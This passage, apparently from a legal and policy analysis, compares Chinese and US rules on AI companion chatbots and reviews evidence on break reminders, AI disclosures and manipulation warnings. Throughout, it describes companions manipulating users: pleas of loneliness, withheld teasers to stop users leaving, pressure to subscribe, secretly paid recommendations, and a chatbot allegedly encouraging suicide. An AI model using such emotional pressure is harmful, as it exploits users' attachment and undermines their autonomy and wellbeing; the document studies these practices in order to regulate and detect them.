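Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms people's lives or health. Character.AI took in $15,000 about every two hours in August 2026. The fines alone would deter few companies of that size, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove companions that break the rules.

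### The six messages under the Measures

| | Message | Likely result | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break reminder | Lawful, and more than the required minimum | Two-hour reminder |
| 2 | Withheld announcement | Unlawful if the user has asked to leave | Exit |
| 3 | Plea of loneliness | Unlawful if the user has asked to leave, and possible evidence of induced dependency | Exit, dependency |
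| 4 | Plea to subscribe to keep memories | Uncertain, but easier to challenge if the plea is false or the cost is high | Manipulated decisions |
| 5 | Secretly paid recommendation | Uncertain under the Measures | Manipulated decisions |
| 6 | "Why not call your sister tonight?" | Lawful | None |

Article 19, the rule on leaving, covers message 2, the withheld announcement, which American and European law can hardly be applied to. But the article does not apply if the companion offers a teaser in the middle of a conversation, before the user has mentioned leaving.

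The right to copy one's data helps with message 4, the plea to subscribe. The draft only let users delete their chat history, while the final text also lets them copy it. A company can no longer truthfully threaten that the record of the conversations will vanish unless the user pays. It can still charge for a companion that remembers them, and that companion may be what an attached user wants to keep.

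The final text no longer names deception, which leaves a gap that Message 5 illustrates. Hiding the tea seller's payment from the user is plainly deceptive, but it is emotional manipulation only if the companion also exploits the user's attachment. Companies also need the user's consent, or another legal basis, to pass conversations to third parties. That would stop a companion from telling the tea company about a user's insomnia, but not from using the insomnia to pick the product. Other Chinese laws on advertising and consumers may fill the gap, since the Measures do not replace existing law.

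The sister in message 6 may also be the user's emergency contact. On an ordinary evening, the companion may suggest that the user call her, but after a clear sign of suicidal intent, the company itself must contact her.

### Paternalism and the state's own aims

Some of these duties would meet strong resistance in countries that let adults make their own mistakes. Many people would accept a call to a relative when a life is in danger. A call about an adult's financial losses is much harder to defend, because the user may have good reasons to hide the losses from family. The two-hour reminder is less intrusive, but the Measures contain no opt-out for adults. A ban on catering to users too much also limits what people may knowingly choose, since some want a companion because it always takes their side.

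Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares American law with the Chinese draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. In Xin's view, American law leaves the form and limits of an artificial relationship to the user and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats the user as vulnerable and aims to build social values into the product. The contrast is useful but oversimplifies the final text, which also includes the right to leave without being held back and the right to copy one's chats. These rights support choices that the user has already made, so a country that rejects paternalism could adopt both. Such a country might want to add an exception, missing from Article 19, for adults who deliberately choose a possessive character.

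Other provisions have little to do with the user's autonomy. Companions may not generate content that harms the nation's "security, honor, and interests", promotes "historical nihilism" (a term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects) or violates "socialist core values". Training data must also conform to those values. The draft also required the data to reflect traditional Chinese culture, but the final text does not.

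These rules limit what an adult may hear from a companion, even in a private conversation the adult started. They also require a kind of steering, because a company that trains its companion to turn away from forbidden political subjects is influencing the user on the state's behalf. The ban on manipulation offers no obvious protection against this. The final text also dropped risks to individual rights from the draft's list of events that trigger a security assessment, leaving only risks to national security, the public interest and the like.

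Identity checks add to the problem, because an adult who has registered under a real name and given a relative's phone number may hesitate to confide anything the authorities would dislike. The same checks help keep children away from companion AI meant for adults, so the CAC could not drop them without weakening the rules' protection of children.

### How companies responded

The largest platforms removed their custom characters instead of adapting them. Tencent withdrew the feature from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that theirs would end on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) found that both features still worked that afternoon, though Doubao no longer let users create new characters. It also found that Doubao's feature was gone by evening. Doubao let users save their conversations until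 15 October and directed them to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new companions. Qwen told users they would lose access to their characters and past conversations when the service closed.

The Measures did not require these closures, since adults may still have virtual partners. Zhang Linghan explains that users had created far too many characters for the platforms to check whether each one had changed from a tool into a companion. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, attributes the risk to long-term memory combined with a fixed persona, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. A company that moves companions to a separate app can apply the stricter rules there and keep its main chatbot outside them.

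This caution hurt some users. China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) interviewed Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in June. Yang had given a Doubao character his voice, his life story and their shared memories, and learned of the closure four days after finishing the character. Yang told the magazine it felt like losing him again. Another user, Cheng Lu, had confided in a character for a year and a half after people had dismissed Cheng's troubles as self-pity. Individual stories can't show whether such attachments are good for people. But companies caused some users emotional harm in complying with a rule meant to prevent it, and the Measures require only that a company announce a closure in advance.

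Smaller companion apps mostly added age and identity checks. Zhumengdao, for example, required adults to verify their real names. MoMood suspended its service from 21 May to make changes. EchoMe left the app stores after the internet regulator in its home district of Hangzhou intervened, and had not returned by 21 July. Sixth Tone reports that several other apps gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification. UBTech, which sells humanoid companion robots to adults for 119,800 to 990,000 yuan, went further than the Measures require by saying its machines were not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners.

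The early enforcement that Chinese newspapers reported mainly concerned sexual content and minors. Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters for violations by 21 July, according to an analyst quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily, though some removals may predate the Measures. On 20 July, the CAC publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) describes the campaign as targeting, among other things, AI characters that produce suggestive content. 彭 also found that one app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, had introduced identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl.

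This follows an older pattern. MiniMax withdrew its companion Glow from several app stores in 2023 over pornographic content, and Shanghai officials summoned Zhumengdao's managers in 2025 over suggestive chats that harmed minors. An inspector can recognise such content in a screenshot, but pressure on adults is harder to establish, and complaints show that it persists. Beijing News found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer website, including one from a user who bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat and then had to pay for a higher tier to get it.

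Academic critics want clearer rules before the authorities take on such cases. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Measures poorly define their central concepts and the responsibilities of different providers. They also consider the standard for identifying vulnerable people too simple and propose adding mental state to it. That would cover a depressed or recently bereaved 40-year-old, who falls outside the special protections for minors and older people. It would also require companies to learn more about their users' minds, and such knowledge makes a companion's appeals effective.

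## State companion chatbot laws in the United States

China forbids companies to hold back users of any age who want to leave. California nearly adopted a broader rule in 2025. A clause in SB 243, a bill by state senator Steve Padilla, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging anyone to use them more, but the legislature deleted it about a week before the final vote. For adults, state laws now mostly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users to crisis services if they mention suicide. The limits on manipulation protect only minors.

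### The clause that California deleted

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that Padilla's first draft covered only minors, but later drafts extended the clause to every user. According to *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, the clause required companies to try to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing, and from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

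The July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 243 (Padilla)*, gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example of what the bill would prevent. On that reading, the clause would have covered message 3, the plea of loneliness, and probably message 2, the withheld announcement. It required no proof of deception or significant harm, and it applied throughout a conversation, not just after a goodbye. But it was so loose that it could also have covered a companion saying "Tell me tomorrow how the interview went", since that encourages further use too. Injured users could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation.

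The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the clause, arguing that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify "preventing all users, especially adults, from experiencing chatbots in this way". The trade association TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill, but their arguments, as printed by the Assembly committee, were mainly about the notices, audits and lawsuits, and about a definition broad enough to include general assistants. The committee replied that people also become attached to general assistants, and the final definition still covers assistants that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

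Amendments of 4 September 2025 removed the engagement clause, with little public argument. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the California Legislature's summary of the amended bill, lists several other changes but omits this one, and still describes the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over four other changes. *SB 243* (2025), from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, still reprinted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the clause a week after it was deleted.

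None of these documents explains the deletion. Fear of a lawsuit is a plausible reason. Padilla had warned in July that constitutional and federal problems could derail the bill, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), gave adults much less protection than the July version.

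| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted version, for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No limit |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes crisis referrals | Much the same |
| Outside checks | Independent audits with a public summary | No audits, but annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
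| Lawsuits by injured users | At least $1,000 per violation | The same |

An adult who has used Replika for months knows that it is software, so the company may not even have to give that person the notice. The crisis protocol could save a life, but it doesn't affect how a companion persuades people in ordinary conversations.

### New York's first law and eleven others

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). It requires notices and reminders that the companion is not human. Its provisions apply to all users, unlike California's safeguards for known minors (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Companies must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general enforces the law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention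 fund (Emerging Technology Observatory, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). Like California's SB 243, the law does not prohibit companions from pleading with adults.

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

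All twelve laws require some form of AI disclosure and a crisis protocol. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors, which typically include reasonable measures against emotional dependency and against manipulative engagement, such as points or rewards. Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, which can protect adults too. Colorado's ban also covers other professions, including dietitians and lawyers.

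Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults, while several other states require this only for minors. The rule would cover a chatbot that insists it is a real person, as Meta's "Big sis Billie" did. It would not cover message 3, because a chatbot can claim to be lonely without claiming to be human. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), the Washington law lets people sue companies and is more prescriptive than Oregon's law or SB 243.

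Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, so the law covers what a chatbot could do as well as what it does. This test is hard for a language model to meet because it can produce almost any sentence under some conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on minors' use of companion chatbots. If companies respond to Connecticut's test by excluding minors, adults may have to prove their age, but they gain no protection from the same interactions.

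Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect that these may shape enforcement. Such rules can define what counts as a sufficient notice or a reasonable age check. They are unlikely to extend the limits on manipulation to adults, because the legislature confined those limits to minors and an attorney general normally cannot broaden them.

The laws focus on minors because most of the cases that prompted legislators to act involved the deaths of teenagers. But adults have also been harmed. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, includes the case of a 23-year-old Texan who had a four-hour conversation about suicide with ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged him. It also quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general described manipulating users to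 increase retention as a dark pattern. They did not limit that description to children, and general state consumer laws still apply to adults.

### Proof of age in New York and California

New York's second law, S9051B, is much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall roughly into four groups.

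| Group | Features on the list |
|---|---|
| Feelings and relationships | Seeming human, alive or emotional; claiming a relationship or authority; personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery; unsolicited questions or remarks about feelings; deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature; other relationship features that the attorney general adds |
| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before |
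| Engagement | Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails |
| Serious harm | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit material |

The law's title refers to minors, but its age rule also affects adults. A company may provide these features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough, so adults in New York will get a restricted chatbot until they pass an age check.

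The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, complained that an earlier version "effectively gates all users", which it saw as contradicting the law's definition of a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The final text keeps both the required check and the definition, but the contradiction matters little in practice because not knowing a user's age doesn't excuse a company from the check.

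The law limits the intrusion somewhat by requiring companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. But the rule covers far more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI that holds a conversation with ongoing, adaptive responses, except tools confined to tasks such as customer service. If someone refuses the check, ChatGPT could be barred from offering them a personal opinion or using what they confided the day before.

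After the age check, the adult gets every feature back, including the emotional appeals. The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa describes, objects to chatbots that make young users feel guilty by simulating sadness when they leave. Message 3 does this, yet the law lets a company send it to any adult who has proved their age. Adults who dislike such pleas could refuse the check and keep the restricted version, if the company offers one. That would work as a crude off switch, but it would also remove most of the warmth and memory that people want from a companion. The European proposal for a separate switch would suit them better.

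The memory rule also shows how a ban can stop helpful messages. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child. The same would apply to an adult who had not passed the check.

California's SB 1119, called "Adam's Law" after the teenager Adam Raine, replaced SB 243's special rules for minors. Governor Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Checking ages will often be easy, because from 2027 another California law requires phones and computers to send apps the user's age bracket. Most companies will therefore probably check ages and not extend the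 protections to adults.

From July 2027, companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to feel emotions, encouraging emotional reliance, or asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The last item describes message 4, the plea to subscribe, almost word for word. The list is much more precise than the clause California deleted in 2025. The group Oakland Privacy asked legislators to apply the bill to all users, but they did not.

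California's standard is also less strict than New York's. A company that took reasonable measures has a defence if its model produces an occasional plea. New York's definition refers to features that produce the listed output "at any point", so a single message might expose a company to a penalty of up to $25,000.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Any limit on what a companion may say to adults must satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the state must show a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means. Laws unrelated to content face an easier test, and courts are more lenient with required disclosures in commerce, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of SB 243. Requiring a notice is therefore much safer legally than banning pleas, which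 may partly explain why adults usually get notices.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought against the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds and let it proceed under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for defective products.

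The California committee's analysis of SB 1119 describes the ruling as a rejection of the First Amendment defence, which is accurate for the motion to dismiss, but the ruling was provisional. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but still allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The product claims could proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Companies and families are making similar arguments in other pending cases.

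### Is an emotional plea speech or conduct?

Supporters of regulation can argue that a limit on pleas governs how a product works. A company that trains a model to lengthen sessions may not care whether the model does so through loneliness, flattery or a cliffhanger. The same analysis cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. She suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system makes a choice that no human made. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein have also questioned how far a machine's output is anyone's protected expression.

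A company may try to avoid blame for a chatbot's plea by saying that no employee wrote it. But the less people had to do with the wording, the harder it is to call the plea the company's own expression. A company that instead defends a possessive character as its creative work has a better speech argument, but it can then hardly disown what the character says. Volokh and co-authors accept that AI output may carry people's ideas when those people craft it meticulously to reflect their views.

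One argument on the other side is that an official enforcing a rule against emotional pleas has to read a sentence such as "I will be lonely if you leave" and judge its message, which courts treat as a sign that a law restricts content. Users also have rights, and an adult may want to hear a jealous character beg, much as another reader enjoys one in a novel. Sunstein accepts that restricting AI speech could violate people's rights, even if the AI itself has none.

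The committee's staff concluded that, until a court rules otherwise, a state can stop AI that is "operating on its own". Their analysis is useful but partisan, since the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, co-authored the bill. The staff were also defending rules for children, whom states have more freedom to protect.

For adults, much would depend on how a legislature wrote the rule. A rule requiring a service to end the session when the user asked would apply whatever the character said, so it would have a good chance of counting as a rule about conduct. A rule against pleas tied to a purchase might face the more lenient test for commercial speech. California's deleted clause had neither advantage, because it covered any encouragement to keep talking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation therefore had a strong objection to that clause, but the objection does not rule out every limit on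 emotional pleas.

S9051B raises a different problem because it restricts lawful conversation until adults prove their age. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, but states may already keep such material from minors. It is much less certain that they may keep a chatbot's opinions or compliments from minors. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa.

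### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has mainly targeted state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* reports that Newsom signed SB 243 three months later despite a White House push against regulation.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal that Congress override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Most of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws passed them after the order.

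Under the order, the proposal to Congress should leave state child safety laws alone. If Congress followed that approach, limits on manipulating minors could survive while rules protecting adults disappeared. Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human would be more likely to be overridden than its rules for minors, because it protects users of all ages. This risk gives cautious legislators another reason to write companion laws for minors only.

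### The six messages under state companion laws

How these laws apply to an adult user depends more on whether the company has established the user's age than on the message. The table covers only the companion laws. S9051B takes effect in January 2027, and the relevant part of SB 1119 takes effect in July 2027.

| | Message | Adult who has passed an age check | California, if the company does not check ages | New York, before the age check |
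|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break reminder | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 2 | Withheld announcement | Lawful | The company may have to prevent it, as discouraging a break | Doubtful, because no item clearly covers it |
| 3 | Plea of loneliness | Lawful | The company must try to prevent it | Unlawful |
| 4 | Plea to subscribe to keep memories | Lawful | The company must try to prevent it | Probably unlawful, because it implies a relationship |
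| 5 | Secretly paid recommendation | Not covered | The company must try to prevent it | Unlawful if the companion presents it as a personal opinion |
| 6 | "Why not call your sister tonight?" | Lawful | Lawful, but the companion may not remember the sister | Unlawful if it draws on an earlier session |

General consumer law applies in every column, so the Federal Trade Commission can act against message 5 even where no companion law covers it.

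New York's list easily covers message 3, because the companion claims a feeling, but it may not cover message 2. "There is something I want to tell you" makes no clear emotional appeal, and the list's item on engagement applies only where engagement overrides safety guardrails. The attorney general could add withheld announcements by regulation if they simulate companionship. California's wording is more likely to cover message 2, because a company that sends a teaser after a goodbye is arguably discouraging the user from taking a break.

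The restricted New York version could block message 6 but allow message 2. If the user mentioned the sister last week, the companion would not be allowed to use that information tonight to suggest calling her. It could still suggest phoning a friend or relative without naming one, but a companion that remembers who matters to the user can make a more useful suggestion.

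## Whether reminders, breaks and warnings work

China requires companion apps to remind users of the time every two hours. New York requires repeated reminders that the companion is not human, and the European Union and other American states require some notice that a chatbot is AI. These are protective nudges, like message 1, the break reminder. Users can ignore them, so they help only if enough people respond. Few researchers have tested such nudges in chatbots, so most of the evidence on how people respond comes from nudges in government letters, on gambling websites and on phones.

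### Nudges in journals and in government

Several governments run "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and messages. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American units, and compared them with nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, a third more than in the comparison groups. The average increase in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, or 8%.

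DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Journals prefer striking results, and a small trial usually reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. They also report in their 2020 working paper that most people who tried to predict the units' results guessed too high, though practitioners were almost exactly right. A lawmaker who expects a lot from a reminder is probably making the same mistake. Still, an effect of 1.4 points can justify a message that costs almost nothing to send.

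A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and put the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unwelcome results went unpublished. The average fell to 0.04. For "assistance", the category that includes reminders, it fell from 0.22 to 0.01, and the data were nine times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. For "structure", which includes default settings, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, so defaults may work well or hardly at all.

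Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes this reading. The correction assumes that true effects spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. But the published estimates, 91% of which are positive, would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The article also calculates that the positive effects in these models average between 0.26 and 0.44 standard deviations.

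The point about symmetry is a good one, but the calculation is less reassuring than it sounds. If effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones will average 0.4, but a regulator cannot order only the nudges that will turn out well. Both sides agree that effects vary greatly, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless. One of the largest effects in the collection came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when the staff served bigger portions. That has very little to do with a pop-up in a chat window, so evidence from settings more like a chat window is more useful.

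### Gambling sites, phones and games

Online gambling is a close match for companion AI, because the user is deep in a session and the company earns money if it continues. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that a gambling site showed to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row. They compared 800,000 sessions with a plain message and 800,000 with a fuller one, which told players how few people play for so long and corrected some common mistakes about winning. Of those who saw the plain message, 0.67% stopped playing, compared with 1.39% of those who saw the fuller one. The fuller wording seems to have doubled the effect, though the study did not assign players at random, and almost 99% of those who saw the fuller message carried on.

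Asking people to set their own limits has also had disappointing results. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 new customers of a Finnish-language gambling site to see either a prompt to choose a deposit limit or no prompt. Prompted customers were more likely to set a limit, but they did not lose less money than the others. Customers who can choose any limit can set one too high to restrict their gambling.

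Time limits on phones have worked better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American adults an app that recorded their phone use, and let a random group set daily time limits for each of their other apps. Over twelve weeks, that group cut its use of social media, video and web browsing by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Unlike a reminder, the tool had users choose a limit in advance, rather than during a session, and then enforced it, though users could choose how hard it would be to override.

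Default time prompts reach everyone, including people who would never look for a setting. TikTok tested one that asked teenagers for a passcode after an hour. It lowered their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky. The subjects were minors, but the test is one of the few cases where outsiders have seen a company's own figures on a protective nudge.

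The default did little, even though defaults have a reputation as the strongest kind of nudge. Defaults usually work through inertia, as when an employee who does nothing stays in the pension plan. With a break reminder, inertia benefits the company, because a user who dismisses the message and does nothing else is still in the chat. A more powerful version would close the conversation after two hours unless the user tapped to continue. This would still be a nudge, because users would lose no option, but it would annoy many of them and could interrupt someone at a bad moment.

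Compulsory limits may not work either. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data covered one segment of the industry and did not separate children from adults, so a drop among children could have gone undetected. Some children may also have played on adults' accounts. If a companion app's time limit applied only to identified users, they could avoid it in the same way.

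### Reminders that the companion is not human

Telling people that they are talking to AI can change how they feel about the conversation, at least at a first meeting. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner they did not know. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model. In the more emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the model than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the model as human.

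This supports a notice at the start, particularly for chatbots that could pass for people. It gives much less support for repeating the notice to someone who already knows. Michal Luria, a co-author of the CDT taxonomy of dark patterns, told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that "very few users" fail to realise they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this does not change how people respond to it. The farewell experiments fit this view, since some participants answered the chatbot's pleas politely although they knew it was software.

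The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 paper. They reason that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. Someone who feels that the companion is their only support may also feel even more alone when reminded that it is not a person. In the worst case, they fear, a suicidal user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, an idea that appeared in the last message of one young person who died.

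The paper is an opinion piece, and no trial supports either danger it describes. MSUToday (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect dependence and how best to phrase them. Their argument is strongest against reminders on a fixed timer, which appear whether the user is asking about recipes or grieving. It is weaker against a notice at sign-up, when the user has not yet formed an attachment that the notice could deepen.

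Advice to legislators conflicts on when to show reminders. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider showing periodic reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment forms. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt when a lonely person is looking for support, and less likely to in calmer conversations. Both positions are plausible, and an experiment that randomised the timing could show which is right.

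A reminder might also work better if it corrected a belief that people hold. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is conscious and has feelings. Most did not think so, but a month with a warm model raised their agreement by about 5 points on a 100-point scale compared with a month with a cold one. A single conversation made no measurable difference. The reminder "I am not human" does not address this belief, because an AI could in principle be lonely without being human. A North Carolina bill cited by Frei and Sparzynski comes closer, since it would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not experience emotions such as love. Nobody has tested whether such a disclosure would weaken the effect of message 3, the plea of loneliness.

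### A watchdog that barks at manipulation

No companion law requires a warning at the moment a chatbot tries to manipulate someone, but researchers have tried one. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. They tested it on 150 American adults, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have had human experiences, brought up a topic the user had not raised or gave harmful advice. Each time, the user had to accept or decline its suggestion.

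| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestion |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| The same briefing, plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss produced results significantly different from no help. In one decision, the chatbot promoted the more expensive, lower-rated of two hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning.

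The result is encouraging but tentative. The researchers had chosen a different main outcome in advance: whether users would flag manipulative messages themselves. None of the interventions improved that, and 80% of participants flagged nothing. With 30 people in each group, the dismissable warning's advantage over the compulsory reply could also easily be due to chance.

People who saw the warnings became more resistant without becoming more likely to report manipulation. A warning might therefore protect users who never learn to spot it. But people may instead have resisted because the barking made them contrary. In the group with the dismissable warning, the dog that gave the alerts missed about one of the ten planned manipulations and barked about four times at messages meant to be harmless. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore probably false alarms. A companion user who got 13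 alerts in 28 messages would soon turn them off.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people tune out repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slows this down. They also mention SHIELD, a system that detects manipulative engagement in companion chatbots. Its developers tested it on artificial single messages, not on users. A trip planner is a poor substitute for a companion when testing warnings, because users have little reason to feel disloyal for rejecting a hotel. When a warning dog barks at a companion's "I miss you", the user may love the companion and have more reason to feel disloyal for heeding the warning.

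### Would less chatting help?

Reminders about time assume that users would be better off spending less time with the AI. The best experimental evidence for this comes from a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). A random group of adults was asked to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and more depressed, grew less satisfied with their lives and ate more dinners alone.

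Smaller trials have had less worrying results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika, a companion app. As *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises it, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Most participants had not sought out a companion, so the trial is weak evidence about users who are already attached.

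In a Canadian trial, first-year students spent two weeks texting an AI friend called Sam, texting a fellow student they did not know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved students' mood compared with the journal, but only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. This supports message 6, the suggestion to call a sister, only indirectly, because the trial tested conversation itself and not a suggestion to have one.

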